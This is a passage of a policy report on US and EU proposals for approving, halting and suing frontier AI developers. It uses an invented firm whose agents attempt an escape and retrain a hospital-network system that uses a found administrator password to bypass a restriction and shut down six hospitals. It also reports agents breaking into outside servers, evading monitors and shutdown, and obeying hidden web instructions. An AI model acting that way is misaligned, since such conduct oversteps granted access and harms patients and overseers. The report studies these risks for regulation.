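Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would give whistleblowers no route for reporting violations and would displace state safeguards. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face breach. Other safety groups were more supportive. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest safety proposal to date but still asked for improvements.

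Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on. The new rules would give officials more information about self-improvement, but an audit requirement does not shift the burden of proof.

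The outline would also change what states may do. As introduced, the bill would stop states from requiring certification or any other approval to develop or release a model, so California could not set up its own approval regime. The revision uses "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state approval law might then be possible, but it is too early to say because Trahan has not released the full text.

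### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill uses similar figures (50 deaths or injuries, or \$1 billion in damage), but evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

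The main difference is the order of events. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect as soon as Larkfield receives it, and Larkfield has to challenge it while its agents are switched off, whereas under Anthropic's draft the agents keep running until a judge decides. That decision need not take long if officials already have their evidence, because a federal judge can grant a temporary order within hours. It could take much longer if officials first had to persuade Larkfield to hand over its test results.

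Anthropic's draft would also limit other agencies' power to act against a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which would bar every federal official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would protect companies from conflicting demands from several agencies. But if a Commerce Secretary did nothing about a model that could help design nuclear weapons, the Energy Department could not restrict the model because of that risk, although it knows far more about such weapons.

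Amodei's November outline appears to set a lower bar for blocking a model, since the government could do so if the risk was "unacceptable", even if the risk was not imminent. Anthropic would strengthen its case by adding the word "unacceptable" to its draft and defining it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to halt AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

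Once a "covered incident" has occurred, the department could order a company to use the shutdown controls that the bill requires. Behaviour nobody intended counts as an incident if it causes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. Interfering with a lawful shutdown or concealing an action from the system's monitors also counts, even if it causes no harm. The response must be proportionate, so the department could slow a system down or suspend some accounts rather than switch everything off. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

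Officials would have an easier case to prove under this bill because they would not have to predict anything, but they also could not act on a prediction. Larkfield's single escape attempt would not count, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

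The exclusions for testing and for unreleased models both matter for the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The department could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument would not overcome the exclusion for unreleased models. The department must update the definitions of the companies and systems the bill covers, so it might be able to include unreleased models. But it can't change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing. Congress should do so, because a system that is building its successor would mostly be used internally.

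### What the executive branch has done

President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before Obernolte and Trahan released an early draft of their bill in June 2026, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The order, Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing, so Larkfield could share its agents with the government before the launch, or decline and launch anyway. If it shared them and the reviewers were alarmed, they would have to rely on persuasion or find another law to use.

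In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

The government had already used a much stronger power. In an article supporting his bill, Lieu writes that on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says officials had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

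Under export controls, a company normally needs a licence to send controlled technology abroad, and sometimes to share it with a foreigner inside the United States. Once the government decides that a model is controlled, the company has to justify the export. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. So although the administration had rejected mandatory licensing, it relied on a licensing law that gives a developer less protection than either House bill would.

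Lieu calls the directive "a blunt trade instrument" that was never designed for AI emergencies, and says officials had no defined risk thresholds and no intermediate options. Trahan has similarly described existing federal governance as "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Republicans complain instead that the government does not enforce the laws it already has, according to a December report from Congress (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

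Both sides can cite the June directive. It took two models offline under an existing law, so the government already has some power to act. But export controls apply to technology that crosses a border or reaches foreigners. They would give officials little power over American employees who use a model inside an American laboratory to build the next one, which is mainly what approval laws for self-improvement would regulate.

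### The European Union's powers

The European Union does not require approval for general-purpose models either. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", without having to prove that a disaster is imminent.

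A dispute over the act's research exemption could weaken these powers. The act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems. However, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a real company's servers count as such conditions. The companies could fairly reply that the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and that their agents got out by accident. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, which may eventually settle the dispute.

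The table shows what would happen to Larkfield's agents after one escape attempt in 10,000 tasks.

| Regime | What someone must show | On 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Larkfield must show that the agents meet the standard | They stay off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary must have adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | They go on sale, but an order could stop them the same day |
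| Anthropic's draft | The government must convince a court of such a risk | They go on sale until a judge rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security must determine that an incident has occurred outside testing | They go on sale |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody has to show anything | They go on sale |
| EU AI Act | The Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern | They go on sale, and the Commission may evaluate them |

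### Would American courts accept an approval law?

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may be the hardest legal obstacle because it can determine who bears the burden of proof. Maryland once required cinemas to get a state board's approval for each film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck the law down and held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court promptly and prove that the film is not protected speech. If publishing a model counts as speech, a law that makes the developer prove safety puts the burden on the wrong party. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to go to court, would fit the rule much better.

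Whether a model is speech remains disputed. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on software for unlocking DVDs, because the ban targeted what the software did. Defenders of an approval law could make the same argument, since the law would regulate what a model can do and not the opinions it expresses. A speech challenge would be most likely to succeed where the law stops someone from posting a model's weights for anyone to download, and least likely where it governs training and internal use, which publish nothing.

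When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts apply this test generously, and in 2025 the Supreme Court used it to uphold a multibillion-dollar telecommunications subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Even so, the Sanders–Casar bill, which leaves the new department to decide how safe a system must be, would be easier to defend if Congress set a rough standard in the text. An agency that tried to build an approval regime out of an old statute would have more trouble, because the court in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

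Due process, the right to fair procedure, is more of a problem for halting powers than for licensing. An emergency order removes a product from sale, while refusing Larkfield a first licence takes away nothing it already had. If the danger is urgent, the government may act first and hold a hearing later. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines at once, noting that an operator who asked for temporary relief would get a decision within five days. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days, which a court might consider slow for a company with one main product.

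Another weakness of the Kill Switch Act is that it would let the department impose fines itself, although *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave defendants facing fines for securities fraud the right to a jury. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the Attorney General sue for penalties in court.

### When the checkers serve the checked

All these regimes depend on officials or verifiers who may come to favour the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, rely on it for information, or answer to a president who wants its share prices to rise. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, who also appoints the Under Secretary, so one political appointee would be responsible for stopping some of the country's most valuable companies. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings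 associated with the current Secretary's family influenced his handling of one of the chipmaker's customers, according to Lau and colleagues. The department says it followed proper procedure.

If a captured regulator only has the power to halt systems, it can do nothing, and there may be no document for a journalist or a court to examine. If it must approve them, it has to sign a decision, which leaves a record of who was responsible. But approval gives a hostile official more power, because delay alone can ruin a company that has annoyed the White House. It can also favour large firms, which can afford long applications, over new competitors. Fixed deadlines and published reasons would reduce both dangers, though a deadline is of little use if systems are automatically approved when the regulator misses it.

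Private verifiers have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses its verifier, and a verifier that refers a client to the Secretary may lose that client. Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent such conflicts when companies select and pay their own auditors, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. That would help, because a verifier with vague standards can please a client without saying anything false.

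Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition to keep verifiers honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could just as easily reward the most lenient verifier, because developers are the verifiers' customers. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A plaintiff could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

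The main penalty for a verifier is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix. That gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. But if only two or three firms can do the work, revoking one firm's licence could leave several developers without a verifier, so the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke it.

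A field experiment on pollution suggests a better arrangement. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had long chosen and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The gain for AI might be smaller, because chimney readings are much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Congress could still copy the arrangement by charging developers a fee and letting the Under Secretary assign the verifiers.

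## Who would pay for harm caused by an advanced AI system?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to pre-deployment approval. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in the same article that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does what would be a crime if a person did it.

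Suppose an authority approves a Larkfield system that maintains computer networks, and Larkfield launches it on 1 March 2027. In June, Larkfield's research agents retrain the system to repair faults faster, and the new version goes out to customers automatically. One night, while fixing a slow server at Northgate, an invented company that runs six hospitals, the system finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to get round a restriction, and shuts down the whole network for 30 hours. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals. Ruth Ellery, who has had a stroke, gets treatment 90 minutes late and never regains her speech. Northgate loses $40 million in income.

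Neither of them can sue the system. American law generally treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). That principle supports holding Northgate, which was using the system, responsible at least as much as Larkfield. The federal hacking statute lets victims sue over losses of $5,000 or more, but only for intentional access, and nobody at Larkfield knew what the system was doing. That leaves negligence and product liability, which are mostly governed by state law.

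### What the patient would have to prove

In a negligence claim, Ellery has to show that Larkfield owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that the failure caused her injury. Courts often judge a precaution by comparing its cost, $B$, with the harm it could be expected to prevent:

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

Here $L$ is the harm an outage would do, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its probabilities without and with the precaution. Suppose the outage does $200 million of harm to patients and hospitals together, and another week of tests would have cut its probability from 3 to 1 per cent. The tests would have reduced the expected harm by $4 million. Larkfield was careless to skip them if they would have cost $2 million, but behaved reasonably if they would have cost $6 million. In the second case, Ellery gets nothing, however badly she is hurt.

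Larkfield would also argue that nobody could have foreseen the shutdown. But courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has admitted its agents bypassed access controls using exposed credentials they had found. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have said publicly that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. A company that has publicly warned of a danger will struggle to convince a jury that it was unforeseeable.

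Causation is harder to prove because Ellery may not be able to show which part of the June retraining led to the shutdown, but she may not need to. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court could draw a similar inference when a maintenance system switches off six hospitals.

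She would still have to prove that the delay cost her her speech. Imagine that 60 per cent of patients like her recover it after prompt treatment, and 35 per cent after a 90-minute delay. The delay clearly did damage overall. But of the patients who do badly after a delay, the share who would have recovered with prompt treatment is only

$$\frac{0.60-0.35}{1-0.35} \approx 38\%.$$

The usual standard is a probability of more than 50 per cent, so she could lose on causation. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery, mostly in claims against doctors. Under strict liability she would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove causation.

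Larkfield could also blame Northgate for leaving the password in a file. In most states, a jury could divide the responsibility between them. If a criminal had tricked the system into shutting down the network, Larkfield could argue that the crime broke the chain of causation, although that defence is weak when Larkfield should have expected the crime.

Product liability would let Ellery focus on the system instead of Larkfield's conduct, if a court accepts that software is a product. Courts long resisted this because product law developed around physical goods, but some have begun to change their minds. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. Courts have also allowed claims about defective design in recent cases over addictive social media, according to Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass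 AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026).

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a system that keeps learning has no fixed design to examine. But here the changes may help Ellery, because a plaintiff often has to show that the maker could have used a safer design. Larkfield had one in the March version, which did the same job more slowly. Larkfield would reply that slow repairs also put patients at risk.

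Northgate is in a worse position than its patient. In most states, a business that loses only money because of something it bought has to rely on its contract to recover the loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If Northgate had signed such terms, it would probably bear the $40 million itself.

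Under strict liability, Ellery would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Several proposals would therefore impose it by statute.

### Two model bills for the states

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published two model bills, neither of which has legal force until a state enacts it.

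The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Such harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths or injuries could come from one event or from separate incidents over twelve months.

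Ellery's claim would depend on the infrastructure clause, which also covers any asset whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on a state's public health or safety. Losing six hospitals for 30 hours might meet that test in Vermont but not in California. If it didn't, she would have to rely on ordinary law. Reserving the harshest rule for the largest harms is reasonable, but a firm threshold would lead to a lot of litigation over which events meet it. The bill also lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but 100 deaths can't be suffered by one person. A court would presumably read the phrase to mean anyone hurt in the event, but the bill could settle this with an additional sentence.

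The June retraining would not protect Larkfield. The bill rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Other developers could share the liability. If Larkfield had built its system on a model from Corran, another invented frontier developer, both would belong to the "chain of development" and Ellery could collect her full damages from either. If a court awarded her $20 million and put Larkfield's share at 80 per cent, but Larkfield was bankrupt, Corran would pay the full $20 million and have little hope of recovering the $16 million Larkfield owed. This rule protects the victim and gives developers a reason to care who builds on their models.

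The bill's liability rule would be hardest on companies that publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or one derived from it. A developer cannot recall a downloaded model or see what people do with it, so a cautious developer would probably stop publishing its frontier models. Some supporters of the bill may want that outcome, but the debate should address it.

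The bill would exempt customers, resellers, cloud providers and universities, unless they are under common control with the developer. It would void any contract that makes someone else cover the developer's liability, so Larkfield could not use a contract to recover from Northgate what it paid Ellery. Arbitration clauses would not bind victims.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no catastrophe threshold. It would treat every frontier model as a product, even one supplied as an online service, and the developer as its manufacturer. Ellery would still have to prove a defect. A court would consider whether people could understand the system and stop it in time, how well Larkfield had protected it, and whether Larkfield had tested it again after a significant gain in ability. An off switch would not be enough if Northgate's staff could not realistically have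 used it during the night.

A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration had caused the harm. Larkfield could not use that exception, because its own agents made the change. It also usually could not blame a customer's fine-tuning, because the bill treats routine fine-tuning as foreseeable.

The clause on records may help Ellery most, because her main difficulty is that nearly all the evidence belongs to Larkfield, the company she is suing. The clause would require Larkfield to keep its logs, test results and incident reports for six years after release, and a court could draw conclusions against the company if they were missing.

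The product bill gives customers less protection from liability than the catastrophe bill does. Northgate could be liable to Ellery for leaving the password in a file. If Larkfield could not pay, Northgate might owe her the full award, depending on how a court read the rule that each defendant is liable "to the extent" that it caused the harm.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems of any size. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it has not become law. Plaintiffs could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), which is sceptical of the bill, describes these as familiar product liability doctrines with important changes.

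The claim over a dangerous defect is a form of strict liability, because Larkfield could lose even if it had "exercised all possible care". But it is a milder form than the Future of Life Institute's, since Ellery would still have to show a defect.

That defect must have existed "at the time of sale or distribution". Northgate bought the system in March, and the agents changed it in June. Ellery could argue that sending out the new version was a fresh distribution, and she would probably win. She would have more trouble if the system had retrained itself on Northgate's own computers, because Larkfield would have distributed nothing new. A bill written for AI should cover that case explicitly. This one addresses part of the problem by counting "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design.

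It is unclear whether Northgate could sue. The bill counts financial loss as harm and has a section on harm "to business or consumer", but it lists only individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general as able to sue. Leaving out businesses may be a drafting error, but as written it would cost Northgate $40 million.

The bill would also make a customer liable when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If Larkfield went bankrupt, Northgate could owe Ellery whatever Larkfield would have owed her. This would help victims, but it could leave a hospital liable for a frontier model it had little ability to test before buying. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American representative to receive court papers, which would make them easier to sue but would not guarantee that anyone could collect the money. Contracts could not unreasonably limit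 a developer's liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

### Blackburn, Khanna and other drafts in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, nearly 300 pages long, on 18 March 2026 (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The proposal would allow much the same legal claims against developers as the AI LEAD Act, according to her office's outline, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Customers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

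The outline adds a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, with minimum safeguards set by the Federal Trade Commission. Ellery never used Larkfield's system, so that duty might not cover her, in which case she would have to sue under the product provisions. The outline would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but preserve general law, including judge-made law. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore survive, but a state version of the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill might be overridden because it would apply only to frontier developers.

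Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would introduce strict liability, according to Sina's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the CNBC report. Stan mentions only the insurance that companies would need before release. The public accounts do not specify which harms the bill would cover, who could sue, or how much insurance would count as "extensive". Developers therefore cannot tell from the term "strict liability" alone whether they would be liable for every bad answer from a chatbot or only for catastrophes.

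Representative Lori Trahan has released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties such as Ellery to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers could not defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

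Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, take a milder approach in their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October. Besides imposing criminal penalties, the bill would make developers liable to victims if they failed to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This would close the gap in the hacking statute because nobody would have to prove that Larkfield meant to break into anything, though Ellery would still have to argue about which safeguards were reasonable.

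None of these drafts is law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing further liability bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), so the new Congress will probably have to choose between these standards.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software that runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

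The June retraining would cause Ellery much less trouble if Northgate's hospitals were in Lyon. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Under the new directive, it loses that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary security update, while the product was still under its control. Larkfield controlled the retraining, so it could not defend itself by showing that the March version was safe.

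Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A change big enough to count as a substantial modification in effect creates a new product, even if it results from the system's own learning. If a customer makes such a change outside the original maker's control, the customer becomes the manufacturer.

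The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order Larkfield to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the system obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. This might help Ellery show what the system did. It would help less with her stroke, because Larkfield could use the figures on recovery to rebut the presumption.

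Only individuals can claim, so Northgate would again have to rely on its contract. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to reveal the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI. If existing tests cannot reveal that a system will misuse a password, Larkfield would have a serious argument that the defect was undiscoverable. That argument would not protect Larkfield under a strict liability rule like the Future of Life Institute's.

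| Law or proposal | Who can be liable | Who can sue | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers | Anyone harmed, and the state attorney general | Six years from discovering the injury |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Anyone with a claim under state product law | The state's usual limit |
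| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Individuals and attorneys general | Four years from discovering the harm and its cause |
| EU directive | Manufacturers, and others such as importers | Individuals | Three years from discovery, and normally ten from the sale |

### Should careful developers pay?

Weil set out the main argument for strict liability in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. American courts impose strict liability for activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI systems on this basis.

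The developers' own warnings support Weil on the first condition. It is more doubtful that AI meets the second, that the activity be uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI, and a court could decide that a system for maintaining hospital networks is as ordinary as a lift. Weil's argument is therefore stronger for training the most powerful models than for selling their routine applications.

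The economic argument is that negligence covers only precautions a court can assess. A jury can decide whether Larkfield should have run another test, but it can hardly judge whether the company should have let agents retrain a hospital system at all.

In the version of the case where the extra tests would have cost $6 million, Larkfield reasonably skipped them. The update has a 3 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $6 million. If the update would bring Larkfield $5 million in profit, Larkfield would release it under a negligence rule, because the company would not have to pay for an outage. Under strict liability, Larkfield would expect to lose $1 million, so it would hold the update back.

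But strict liability can also block a worthwhile update. If faster repairs would also save Larkfield's customers $4 million that it cannot charge them for, the update does $9 million of good for $6 million of expected harm, yet strict liability still blocks it. This is the best argument that strict liability deters useful products. It is strong for ordinary software, where most of the benefits go to users and the harms are small, but much weaker for a system whose failure could kill thousands of people, because the expected harm can then exceed any plausible benefit.

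Critics also worry that strict liability favours large firms, because they can survive a $1 billion judgment that would bankrupt a new competitor. The Future of Life Institute's bills mostly avoid this problem, because a company that can afford a training run of $10^{26}$ operations is not small. A firm with few assets may also take strict liability less seriously than a large firm, because it can lose no more than it owns. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage but make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

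The hardest objection to answer is that developers should not be liable for their users' crimes. Carmakers, for example, do not pay when a driver deliberately runs someone over. Yet the institute's catastrophe bill would make a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by" its model, even when a terrorist had defeated good safeguards. The bill's supporters can reply that the developer chose to build something a terrorist would want, while the victims had no choice.

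The Institute for Law & AI suggests a narrower rule. It says Congress could consider strict liability for malicious use of a model that its developer no longer controls, either because someone stole the weights or because the developer published them. Congress could instead require developers to keep their weights secure.

A sensible statute could go a little further and make developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause without being asked to act. For crimes that users commit with a system the developer still controls, it could make the developer liable only if its safeguards were unreasonable. Larkfield would then pay for the shutdown at Northgate however well it had tested its system, but if a criminal had used the system to cause the shutdown, Larkfield could argue that its safeguards were reasonable. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as when an agent follows a hidden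 instruction on a web page that a well-built agent should have ignored.

Even strict liability has little effect on a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue. Weil proposes to bring some of that risk into smaller cases through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish or deter. If a decision has a probability $p$ of causing an ordinary lawsuit and $q$ of causing an unpayable harm $H$, the extra damages in the ordinary lawsuit would need to be roughly

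$$D = \frac{qH}{p}.$$

Suppose the June retraining also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster. With $p$ at 3 per cent, Larkfield would owe about $330 million in punitive damages on top of the $200 million in compensation. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be about $3.3 billion. No jury could tell which figure was right. The larger award would also be about 17 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The proposal would therefore need new legislation and a better way to estimate $q$.

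### Would insurers cover it?

A judgment is worth little to Ellery if Larkfield cannot pay it, which is the main reason to require insurance. Insurers currently do not offer enough cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is a quarter of the harm at Northgate and a twentieth of the Future of Life Institute's threshold for property damage.

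Specialist AI insurers estimate that the largest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that these developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The companies have ordinary policies for general liability and cyber incidents, but a large AI claim could exceed the limits of those policies.

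Insurers would have difficulty pricing the risk. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a premium that just covers the expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million. Claims may also arrive together. House fires mostly happen one at a time, so premiums from other homeowners can pay for them. But if Larkfield's faulty update goes to 2,000 customers on the same night, a single mistake could lead to thousands of claims.

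Even a small insurance policy can be useful, because insurers often base it on simulated tests of how frequently the system makes errors. That gives someone outside Larkfield a financial reason to look for faults. But an insurer that would pay at most $50 million has no reason to study a danger that would cost $50 billion, since it would pay no more than it would for a $50 million loss.

Khanna's requirement for "extensive" insurance could amount to a ban. If "extensive" meant $10 billion of private cover, no developer could release a model until the insurance market had grown many times over. If it meant $50 million, developers could comply, but most victims of a large disaster would get nothing from the policy. Congress could let the richest companies prove that they have the assets to pay, require developers to insure one another, or have the government cover losses above a set amount.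 Some industry officials have already asked for government support of that kind.

The most developed precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs insurance for nuclear power. A Washington panel discussed it as a model for AI in October, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*. Each American nuclear plant carries private insurance. If the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, the owners of all the other reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

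Fewer than 100 nuclear reactors share that bill. If six frontier AI developers shared it, each would owe about $2.7 billion, which the richest could afford and a newer company probably could not. Pooling liability would also give each developer a direct interest in its competitors' safety, and developers might be better than an insurer at spotting dangerous practices. The cap on liability is harder to justify for AI, because nobody knows how large the worst accident would be.

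Khanna's requirement also leaves a gap in timing, because companies would need insurance only before releasing a model. The breach at Hugging Face came from tests of models that OpenAI had not released. If Larkfield's system had broken into Northgate's network during training, a policy that began at launch would have paid nothing. A requirement for self-improving systems would have to apply from the start of training.

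## Should approval protect a developer from being sued?

If Ruth Ellery sues over the Northgate shutdown, Larkfield will point out that a public authority examined and approved its network maintenance system before launch. Software companies rarely have this defence today. Larkfield will argue that it did what the law asked and that a jury should not overrule the authority's experts. Ellery will answer that those experts never examined the version that shut down the hospitals.

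Congress could avoid this argument by choosing either approval or lawsuits, but each does something that the other does badly.

### Why a law might use both

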